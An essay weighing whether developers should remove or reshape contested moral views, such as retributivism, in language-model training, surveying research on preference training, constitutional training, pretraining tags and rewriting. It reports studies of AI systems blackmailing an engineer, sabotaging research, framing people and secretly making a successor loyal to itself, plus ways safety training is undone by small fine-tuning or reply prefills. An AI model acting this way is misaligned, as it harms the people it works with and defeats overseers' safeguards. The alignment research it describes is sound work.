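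In the audit, models refused to attach a degrading description to a caste in 8.7% of cases but refused a flattering one in only 1.0%. A shaped model could show a similar asymmetry about moral desert. It might never say that the spiteful thief deserves a longer sentence, yet readily say that the thief who acted under pressure deserves mercy. The two thieves would still receive different sentences because of what they deserve, as a retributivist would want, so the developer's training pairs would have to cover mercy as well as severity.

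### Whether a retained view comes back

The main objection to shaping is that a view the model still represents can return. Lee and colleagues restored their model's toxicity without retraining, and they cite work in which as few as 100 training examples undid a model's alignment. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which disabling a selected 3% of a model's parameters undid its safety training, and another in which such training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. If shaping worked the same way, a user might recover the shaped model's retributivist advice by supplying the opening words of the reply.

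One reply is that the fragility comes from narrow training and that broader training lasts longer. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, from medicine to law, each with criteria for one of fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. A version trained only on health conversations also improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception.

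The model also resisted harmful prompts better, and it lost less of its good behaviour when the researchers trained it to give unsafe medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to isolate the causes. Most people approve of the traits in their study, so a model may already associate them with one another and with being a good assistant. Preferring rehabilitation to retribution is more contested, so the rest of the model's character may reinforce it less.

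A second reply is that the objection is strong for hazardous biology but weaker for retributivism. In biology, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted retraining far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards. Retributivism, however, is simple enough that a user can explain it to a filtered model in a paragraph. A lapse in a shaped model also usually produces only an argument found in any law library, although a lapse in a system that advised real judges would be serious. And the developer can reverse the training after a change of mind, just as an attacker can.

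### Narrower answers

Preference training also raises the opposite worry, that it works too well and leaves the model expressing only one view. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that judges prefer the rehabilitative reply in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, and that the model starts out giving each reply equally often. With β at 1, training leads it to give the retributivist reply 12% of the time, the same rate at which judges prefer it. With β at 0.5 the share is 1.8%, and with β at 0.1 it is about two in a billion. Any β below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference, and a very small one makes the minority's reply as rare as successful filtering might.

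Experimental evidence also supports this. In trials by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strongly amplified a position the model already favoured. They also cite studies in which preference training reduced the variety of words and ideas in models' writing. Fine-tuning on examples can narrow answers too. After one model was trained on real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. A user would learn little about why anyone holds retributivism from a model that answers every question about punishment neutrally, even though its answers don't reject the view.

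The effect could build up over time. Bhatia and colleagues point out that developers often use models to write and score preference data, and that this data can leave out much of the diversity in human values. If shaped models wrote the next generation's examples, retributivism might become rare in the training data even if no one decided to filter it out.

These results describe what models say by default, and a model that expresses few views by default can still know many. The developer wants the model to recommend treatment nearly every time a user asks for its advice, but to describe retributivism when a user asks what Kant thought. Preference pairs can teach this distinction. When the prompt asks for the best case for retributivism, the better reply would be one that retributivists recognise as their own, and the worse reply would be a caricature. Without such pairs, the training might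 weaken the model's descriptions of retributivism along with its retributive advice, because nothing in the data would show that only the advice is unwanted.

### Training with stated reasons

The training described so far gives the model judgements about which reply is better, but not the reasons for them. Developers increasingly also write down what they want from a model. Anthropic's constitution describes the character it hopes its Claude models will have, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. One way to use such a document is constitutional AI. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this as a process in which written principles guide the revision and evaluation of a model's replies, and a preference model built from those evaluations then supplies the reward. The paper also observes that the people who later use the model may not share the judgements built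 into this process.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training examples with and without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

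They then produced new replies to such scenarios using added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and they deleted these instructions before training. Training on replies produced with the most effective instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The reasoning was in the visible reply rather than in hidden thinking. Another dataset, with only 3 million tokens, did as well as a set of these scenarios about 28 times its size. Its situations were unlike those in the test because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

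In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations did. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's summary of the work, connects the results to a hypothesis from the company's earlier discussion of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both works best. They suspect that a model falls back on habits from pretraining when its later training covers too few situations, and principles may help fill those gaps.

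The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the instructions changed whole replies, which may have improved in other ways too. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, although the unrevised replies were already thoughtful advice of a kind. The quality of the replies evidently mattered a great deal. Blackmail is also an easy case, because hardly anyone defends it.

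Including reasons in the training examples has another advantage when a view is contested, because the model has to represent the view it rejects in order to learn to write the reasons. In the island case, an example without reasons would contain only the recommendation that the man stay out of prison. An example with reasons would add that many people think he deserves to suffer, that this belief explains their anger at the trick, and that the model gives the belief no weight because it does not regard anyone's suffering as good in itself. The reasons also show a user which premise to dispute.

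The model may learn to recite the explanation without reasoning from it. Kutasov and colleagues see a similar risk with documents, since a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. A developer could check by varying the facts the explanation relies on. If the model says it opposes prison because prison would do nothing to rehabilitate the man or protect the public, it should change its advice when told that a year in prison would reliably do both. If its advice stays the same, it is probably not based on the stated reason.

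## Adding, labelling and rewriting text during pretraining

A developer who thinks post-training comes too late can shape the model during pretraining without deleting the rival view. Suppose the training text includes an essay defending retributivism. The developer could leave it alone and add documents in which an AI system recommends rehabilitation and explains why. They could also tag the essay as unwanted, or have another model rewrite it with moral commentary. Of these methods, only rewriting removes the retributivist's own argument from the training text, replacing it with another model's account.

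### Adding examples of the wanted conduct

Tice and colleagues matched their added documents to their test questions. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write most of the questions from blog posts, essays and interviews about AI safety. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system's goals. For each of 2,671 such questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents.

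The table shows how often each model chose the misdeed over the good action, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns cover the questions with matching documents and show results after post-training, first with no description of the model's role and then with the model told that it was an AI assistant.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | After post-training, no role | After post-training, AI assistant |
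|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Unfiltered, good examples at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 |

The good examples worked on the held-out questions too, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the textbook covers many of the same dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power, so the model did not have to generalise far. Bad examples spread throughout training had a much weaker effect, raising the rate by six points on the matched questions and hardly at all on the others.

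Each document also explained why the AI system had avoided the other action. Tice and colleagues note that the good examples often showed a system considering a misdeed before rejecting it, while the filtered model had probably never encountered the considerations involved. The most successful models therefore learned about the unwanted conduct together with reasons against it. A developer could write similar documents about the burglar, in which an assistant explains what a retributivist would say he deserves and then why it recommends treatment. Tice and colleagues did not test documents without explanations, so the benefit may have come mostly from the examples of good conduct.

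Sentencing also differs from their questions because there is less agreement on the right answer, for example about whether a burglar deserves prison. The right answers to their questions were evidently obvious to a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misdeed less than 1% of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would.

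The documents also had to be quite specific. Tice and colleagues tried adding general fiction about admirable AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it helped much less. They suggest this could be because stories spend many words on plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. Novels about humane probation officers might likewise do little to improve a model's sentencing advice.

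### What post-training changed

Filtering had less effect after post-training but still helped. With no role description, its advantage over unfiltered text fell from 14 points to 4. When Tice and colleagues told the models they were AI assistants, which is closer to how they had tested them before post-training, the advantage was still about 10 points.

The advantage largely disappeared among models whose training also included good examples throughout. With no role description, the unfiltered version chose the misdeed 13.2% of the time and the filtered version 15.6%. With the assistant instruction, the figures were 12.4% and 10.6%.

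Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout chose misdeeds less often after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But a model given bad examples only at the end chose misdeeds about 46% of the time after post-training, so exposure alone cannot explain the improvement. The first model's rate had also fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad examples in its training data was unchanged, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

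The good examples changed the model's default behaviour, but some kinds of later training could still override it. Further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions left the rates of misconduct roughly unchanged. But training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations made the models misbehave broadly, whichever text they had been pretrained on. After the financial training, the model pretrained with good examples recommended that a world ruler impose "absolute censorship".

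### Labelling unwanted text

Tagging lets a model learn from unwanted text while learning that it is unwanted. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to predict the text given its score. A user can then ask for high-scoring text. In models of about 100 million parameters, this method produced less toxic writing than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

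Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They then inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in the unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. Safe passages never contained the tag, so a model could learn to expect it when a text was becoming harmful.

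SafeBeam, their method for using these expectations, keeps several possible continuations as the model writes. At each step it calculates how likely the tag is to come next after each one, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest.

Suppose a developer has tagged retributivist text, and the model is completing "The burglar should" with these options:

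| Continuation | Probability of the continuation | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| be punished | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| receive treatment | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| suffer for it | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| repay the victim | 0.1 | 0.04 |

SafeBeam would discard "be punished" and "suffer for it", leaving treatment as the most likely answer, although the model had originally given punishment the highest probability. The model would still represent retributivism, and might still act on it whenever SafeBeam was off.

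Tags leave a retributivist's argument almost intact, so they suit a developer who wants the model to understand it. SafeBeam could undo this advantage by steering the model away from retributivist sentences even when a user asks what Kant believed. The model would then behave like one that refuses to discuss the view, so the developer might switch SafeBeam off for such questions. A separate tag for retributivism could help the model recognise the view, whereas a single tag for all unwanted text would group Kant's arguments with fraud and hate speech.

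### Rewriting text with moral commentary

Maini and colleagues rewrote much of the unsafe text instead of leaving it out. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters turned text scored from 1 to 3 into material such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and child. These versions were meant to keep the information while explaining why the subject was sensitive. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refused a harmful request, and those refusals were then used to create short moral lessons.

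Maini and colleagues compared these methods by measuring how often models complied with harmful requests. After safety training, nearly all the models refused nearly all of these requests. Because even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
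|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags | 8.4% |

The first three rows are the most relevant to whether to remove a view. Training only on safe text left the model more vulnerable than training on everything. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text made it less vulnerable than either. Maini and colleagues infer that a model that never encounters harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture that filtering works poorly against propensities.

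The comparison doesn't establish why rewriting helped. The rewritten text contained both information about harmful subjects and disapproval of them, and the disapproval alone might have been enough. Researchers could test this by training one model on the rewritten text and another on an equal amount of general moral advice that never mentions those subjects. If both models improved equally, the information about harmful subjects would have contributed little.

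The later rows are even less informative about moral reasoning. An improvement is unsurprising because refusals and moral lessons closely resemble the behaviour that scores well on the test. Maini and colleagues write that the moral lessons suggest the model "begins to internalize principles", but they measured only whether it complied with harmful requests, and a model could refuse every request without being able to give a good reason.

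The tags worked much better when they were introduced in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. This is some evidence that a distinction between wanted and unwanted text lasts longer if a model learns it early. The result does not show that the model would distinguish retributivism from revenge, because one tag covered every kind of harm.

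### What a rewritten view loses

The texts that Maini and colleagues rewrote include the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the original caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third lies on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees. A parent explains that this was a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism, and that some people did not believe in treating everyone with kindness.

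The parent's moral judgement is right. A model loses nothing by not reading a fair defence of lynching, but it may lose some understanding of how lynching happened. The opening of the rewritten conversation omits the date, the town and the fact that people bought the postcards, so a historian would need the original caption. The postcard sales show how ordinary people could treat a murder as entertainment, which "a lack of understanding and respect" hardly explains.

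Such losses matter more when the rewritten text defends a view that might be correct. Under Maini and colleagues' scoring instructions, text with brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs or controversial topics scores 2. A philosophical defence of retributivism could easily score at least that much, and the pipeline would then rewrite it. An angry demand that murderers suffer might score 4 and be turned into a refusal. The model might therefore never be trained on the view in the words of anyone who held it.

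The rewriting instructions also require every sentence to be safe when read alone, which is difficult for an argument because it has to state premises that its critics reject. Herbert Morris's defence of punishment, for example, starts from the benefits that people receive when everyone obeys the law. Someone who breaks the law keeps those benefits while avoiding the burden of self-restraint, and punishment removes this unfair advantage. A rewritten version might read: "Some people think punishment makes things fair, but hurting someone does not undo the harm." A model trained on this would learn that retributivists care about fairness, but not what they think is unfair or why they would object to giving a burglar twenty years.

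Such a model would know retributivism only from its critics, the defect Mill warned against. Rewriting may make this defect harder to notice, because the developer could point to thousands of documents about retributivism in the training data.

Maini and colleagues tried to avoid such losses. Their early instructions produced bland summaries that skipped important details, so they revised the instructions repeatedly and told the rewriting model not to eliminate any ideas. Models trained on the resulting text did about as well on nine general tests as a model trained on the original text. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 35.2% to 33.0% when the training text combined safe and rewritten material. Neither kind of test measures whether a model can reconstruct an argument that appeared in its training text only in passages that condemn it.

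A developer could train the model on Morris's essay as he wrote it, followed by a separate reply that denies one of his premises. This would give the model the reasons on both sides and make clear which position the developer prefers. Nobody appears to have compared this method with rewriting. Keeping the original text would be unsuitable for instructions on making a weapon, because the instructions themselves are dangerous, but an essay on desert poses no such risk.

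### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether Maini and colleagues' methods work best when used from the start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They gave some models the rewritten text and refusals from the start, some only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and some only safe text throughout.

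The best starting point depended on the method used to generate text. Under ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest immediately after pretraining, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn when the tag was likely to appear. Even with SafeBeam, models with a delayed start were more resistant to optimised adversarial prompts.

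Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need stable concepts before it can learn well from lessons about harm. Something similar could be true of moral views, since a model that has not yet learned what laws, burdens and fairness are would learn little from a reply to Morris. The experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because models that started on the rewritten text earlier also trained on more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not consistently make models safer. Several of them had also worked on the earlier study and they used the same data, so their finding about safe-only text is not independent confirmation.

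A linear probe on the model's last layer also separated safe from harmful text more accurately when the interventions began earlier, especially if they included tags. The model had evidently learned to distinguish the two more clearly. To confirm that a model represents a moral view, the developer would also need to check that it represents the reasons behind the distinction.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good AI conduct only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and used about a tenth as many added tokens. After post-training, the model given the examples late chose misdeeds 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given them throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing model on arguments for rehabilitation, or try several versions of them, without repeating all of pretraining.

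### Values from the first token

A more ambitious proposal would build the developer's values into all the training text. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers now teach a model nearly everything it knows before trying to give it values, so those values remain superficial. They propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single character who learns from teachers, relatives and friends. Lessons would progress from simple ideas to difficult dilemmas and reflect a chosen set of values "from training token 1 onward".

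In the simplest version, the character says it is reading *Moby Dick* and the text of the novel follows. A more elaborate version might replace an encyclopedia article on forestry with a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains how to manage a forest and why people should care for it. Existing models would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues expect this to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate, so that a user could not easily get the model to use its abilities against its values.

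The same inseparability would be a disadvantage if the values were wrong. Suppose the character learned about courts, prisons and crime from teachers who always treated desert as a primitive superstition. If a developer later came to think retributivism had some merit, they might be unable to change the model's attitude without disturbing its knowledge of criminal law. The proposal makes the problem worse by having an existing model write the lessons, because the new model would learn that model's mistakes along with its values.

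Aydin and colleagues concede that such a model "might not easily switch roles", but answer that a product has little value if a cunning prompt can subvert it. This is a good answer to someone who wants to sell the same model for incompatible purposes, but it does not help a developer who has discovered a mistake. Difficulty in switching roles could also affect ordinary use. A model asked for the best case for retributivism has to speak temporarily as someone who believes it, and a model with one deeply established character might object to the view instead.

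Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, so it is uncertain whether their method would make values and knowledge inseparable. Results from Tice and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since models they had trained on good examples misbehaved after a little training on bad advice. But those examples made up only about 1% of the text, and none of the models was trained on text with a single character running through all of it. A fully rewritten corpus might have a much stronger effect.

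The simplest version of the proposal doesn't have to make rival views harder to understand. A character who reads *Moby Dick* in full could also read Kant in full, and then explain where it disagrees with him. If the developer later changed their mind about punishment, they could find the character's comments on it and replace them before training the next model. If the developer had instead included the rejection of moral desert in conversations about school, work and family life, it would be much harder to find every relevant lesson.

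## Moral reasoning with and without rival views

Keeping retributivism in a model while training it to prefer rehabilitation takes more work than leaving the view out, but it may be worthwhile because good moral reasoning needs rival views. The argument is that a moral belief is justified only if it survives the best objections to it, and that careful moral reasoning compares whole moral outlooks as well as judgements about particular cases. A model that doesn't represent the rival outlooks, the argument continues, can't test its beliefs against those objections or make those comparisons. Each of these claims is too strong as stated, but a weaker version of the argument holds.

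### Meeting the best objections

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that someone who can't refute the other side's reasons, and doesn't even know them, "has no ground for preferring either opinion", even if their own reasons are good and nobody has refuted them. A model filtered to remove rival moral views might recommend treatment for a burglar because treatment makes another burglary less likely. A retributivist can accept that prediction and reply that it has nothing to do with what the burglar deserves. A model that can't recognise this reply can't tell whether its own reason settles the matter.

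Mill also argues that people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it, in its "most plausible and persuasive form", rather than from teachers who add a refutation. Training text that a developer has rewritten with moral commentary does not meet this condition. Mill observes that people who admit they are fallible seldom doubt any particular opinion they feel sure of, and that they rely most on opinions shared by everyone around them. Successful filtering would put a model in a similar position, since none of its training documents would defend the view its developer rejects.

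Taken literally, though, Mill's demand is too strong. Most people are justified in believing that slavery is wrong, even though hardly any have read its ablest defenders. They can rely on others having examined the case for slavery. A developer could likewise examine retributivism and reject it, so that the model wouldn't need to examine it.

This defence works only for doctrines that are discredited, and courts still use ideas of retribution. *Incorporating Legal Logic into Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system for predicting which offenders receive probation. The paper separates retributive factors, such as how someone committed a crime and what harm followed, from preventive ones. It also describes two theories of how to decide on probation. The dual-track theory counts both kinds of factor, while the single-track theory counts only prevention, because the court has already considered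 retribution in setting the sentence. A model with no idea of desert couldn't explain to a law student how these theories differ.

A model that relies on its developer's examination of retributivism also can't continue that examination when a user offers a new argument, because it has learned that the earlier arguments failed but not why.

### Comparing whole moral outlooks

The demand to compare outlooks comes from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in light of relevant arguments and theories, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

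*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts a narrow and a wide form of the method. In the narrow form, a person looks for the simplest principles that fit their considered moral judgements, much as a linguist writes a grammar that fits what speakers already find correct. The wide form also considers several moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls's formulation covers "all possible descriptions to which one might plausibly conform one's judgments".

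In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels argues that narrow reflective equilibrium isn't enough. If a moral theory consists only of judgements and the principles that generate them, it can be justified only if the judgements have some special authority. Wide reflective equilibrium adds background theories, for example about what persons are like, which can support or undermine both the judgements and the principles.

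Suppose a reasoner starts with four judgements about punishment:

- No court may punish an innocent person.
- A burglar should not get twenty years merely to deter other burglars.
- Prison would be pointless for the man in the island case.
- The pretend sentence on the island is nevertheless unjust.

A theory that justifies punishment only by rehabilitation easily explains the third judgement but conflicts with the fourth. In narrow equilibrium, the reasoner could drop the fourth judgement and add a rule protecting the innocent. In wide equilibrium, they would also consider retributivism, which explains the first, second and fourth judgements with a single idea but requires rejecting the third. Fit alone doesn't decide between the theories, so the reasoner turns to background arguments. If nobody has the kind of freedom needed to deserve punishment, retributivism can't justify punishing anyone,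 and the feeling that the island sentence is unjust rests on a mistake. A model without retributivism could also drop the fourth judgement, but only because it conflicted with the rehabilitation theory.

One objection is that sound judges often reason from cases alone. A judge may know how courts sentenced earlier burglars, notice how the present one differs, and decide well without comparing theories. Much contemporary ethics likewise appeals directly to intuitions or considered judgements, as an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. And if some considerations don't count as reasons at all for a virtuous person, that person may have little to compare.

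The objection shows that a reasoner can manage without the theory of retributivism, but not that they can manage without the considerations behind it. A judge who sentences the spiteful thief more severely than the thief whose partner threatened him is responding to what each thief deserves, even if she has never read Kant. If a developer removed only the philosophical defences of retributivism, a model could still reason from such cases. If the developer somehow removed the concept of desert as well, the model would treat many precedents as arbitrary. Good moral reasoning therefore needs the considerations behind serious rival views and, in disputed cases, some understanding of how those views organise them.

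### Supplying the rival view in the prompt

Perhaps the model doesn't need to have learned those considerations in advance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology supplied in a prompt, and a moral view is easier to explain than virology. A model can also look up a view. *UR²* (2025) describes a way to train models to search while they reason. In one example, a model couldn't find the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's form of retributivism directly, so it searched for the main types of retributivism, read about proportionality and desert, and inferred the answer. This model had probably encountered retributivism in its training, so the example doesn't show how well a filtered model would do.

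The user in that example asked about retributivism by name. Someone who asks only how long a burglar should spend in prison may not know that an important view is missing. The developer could instruct the model to search for opposing views before giving sentencing advice, but the model would still have to identify which results mattered.

Models are also easily swayed by whatever argument they receive. For *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recorded which of two actions three models chose in 30 dilemmas, then replaced each model's reasoning with an argument written by an expert in moral philosophy. The models changed their choice between 1.3% and 9.6% of the time when the argument supported it, and between 80.7% and 92.3% of the time when the argument supported the other action. Because the argument replaced the model's own reasoning, one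 from a user might have less influence.

A user's arguments, and even their wording, can change a model's position. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that arguments in a prompt reversed models' positions on questions about punishment and other topics, though rarely on child abuse. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing contested political terms made open-weight models (those anyone can download) switch sides in 16.9% of comparisons, and three closed models in 4.2%.

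These results weaken the case for relying on the prompt, because a filtered model would depend on the prompt's writer for both the rival view and the standard for judging it. They also weaken the case for shaping, which lets a model weigh rival views but doesn't ensure that it will. The models in these experiments had received ordinary training and presumably already represented many of the opposing arguments, yet they often followed the latest one.

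### Moral understanding and correct belief

Alison Hills's work on moral understanding helps to explain what a model would lack if it only gave the right answers. She distinguishes understanding why something is wrong from knowing that it is wrong, and even from knowing the reason. Someone who understands why twenty years in prison is too long for a burglary can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can do the same for similar cases, such as a long sentence for shoplifting.

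*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys explanations of why it seems odd to take someone else's word on a moral matter. One is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. Preference training without reasons is a little like moral testimony, since the model learns that the reply recommending treatment is better but not why.

Hills's account gives only limited support for keeping rival views. A model could explain how treatment helps a burglar, and apply that explanation to a shoplifter, without representing desert. But it would need to represent desert to explain why the burglar's guilt does not call for a longer sentence, which a retributivist would want to know.

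Other philosophers doubt that a lack of understanding matters so much. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony provides at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. On this view, a court that wanted only correct sentences could use a model with little understanding, provided the court had good reason to think the sentences were correct. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters. If so, a filtered model that reliably recognised which sentences were just would have some moral understanding, even if it explained them badly. But missing a consideration such as desert could make its judgements less reliable in unfamiliar cases, unless the developer is right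 that desert never matters.

### How shaping can make a concept harder to notice

These arguments favour shaping only if the model can still use its representation of the rival view. *Aligned but Blind*, Sun and colleagues' study of racial concepts, gives the best reason to doubt that it always can.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched pairs. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. The explicit version asked how strongly it agreed that black was more related to one object and white to the other. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit stereotypes and pair "black" with the negative word about half the time. Post-training brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model close to this standard on the explicit prompts but moved it further away on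 the implicit ones, where stereotyped pairings rose to 91.4%.

This may happen because the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model gave stereotyped pairings only 38.5% of the time. When they told it to consider black and white purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no instruction, so it was apparently doing that already.

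To check this internally, they asked a version with 8 billion parameters whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then replaced the placeholder's activations with those for "black" and "white", or for the names, from the other prompts. Their race-blind score is

r = ΔP<sub>colour</sub> − ΔP<sub>race</sub>,

where each ΔP is the change in the probability of that answer, averaged over the layers from which the activations came. A positive score means that the activations favour colour, and a negative one that they favour race.

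| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | Names | "Black" and "white", purely as colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After post-training, implicit | 0.188 | −0.345 | 0.189 |
| After post-training, explicit | 0.005 | −0.334 | 0.096 |
| Before post-training, implicit | −0.022 | −0.038 | −0.022 |
| Before post-training, explicit | −0.051 | −0.042 | −0.030 |

The models still represented race after post-training. The names evoked it more strongly than before, but the ambiguous words no longer did. In a separate test, in which models generated descriptions of their own activations, post-training cut the number of race-related descriptions for implicit prompts by 74.4%.

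Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the smaller model by making it more aware of race. Stereotyped pairings fell when they inserted activations from a phrase clearly about race, but only if they did so in the early layers. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained the model on 431 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, each pairing an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" with a reply that treated the words as racial. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Training only the first 20 layers worked equally well, while training only the last 12 left the rate at 58.7%.

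Training the early layers also reduced the model's agreement with openly stated stereotypes, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% after training the early layers and 0.7% before the repair.

Sun and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't register race doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. The repairs support this, but not conclusively. The contrast between explicit and implicit bias came from the larger model, but the patching and repair experiments used the smaller one, which still agreed with most explicit stereotypes after post-training. The replies used for fine-tuning also mentioned discrimination, so they may have taught the model to oppose stereotypes as well as to notice race. Inserting activations avoided that problem but had a smaller effect.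 All the models came from one family, and the ambiguity involved only one pair of words.

Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that shaping always preserves representation. The harm came from post-training, the stage in which a developer would teach a model to prefer rehabilitation. If the developer marks the appeal to desert as the worse reply in every training pair, the model might stop recognizing when desert is at issue. Removal carries a similar risk, since Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakened the recognition of toxicity. For shaping, Sun and colleagues' repair suggests that the developer could add sentencing questions that never mention desert, with replies that point out its relevance before recommending treatment.

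### Reasoning within frameworks that models do not favour

After ordinary post-training, models can still argue from moral theories that they may not favour. Chiu and colleagues tested this with 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, asking 14 models to reason within the assigned theory. Experts in moral philosophy wrote and weighted the criteria for each case using only that theory, and another language model decided which criteria each answer met. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for the models' reasoning before they answered and for their final answers.

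| Theory | Central idea | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles that everyone could follow | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | Produce the most happiness | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Follow principles nobody could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a person of good character would | 58.0 | 73.5 |
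| Gauthier's contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested people would agree to | 56.7 | 68.8 |

The models' default preferences do not fully explain these differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models explained their moral choices mainly in utilitarian terms in most of the languages it tested, but mainly in deontological terms in Hindi. Yet the models Chiu and colleagues tested reasoned at least as well within Kant's theory as within Bentham's. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that a model can reason well within a theory it doesn't use by default.

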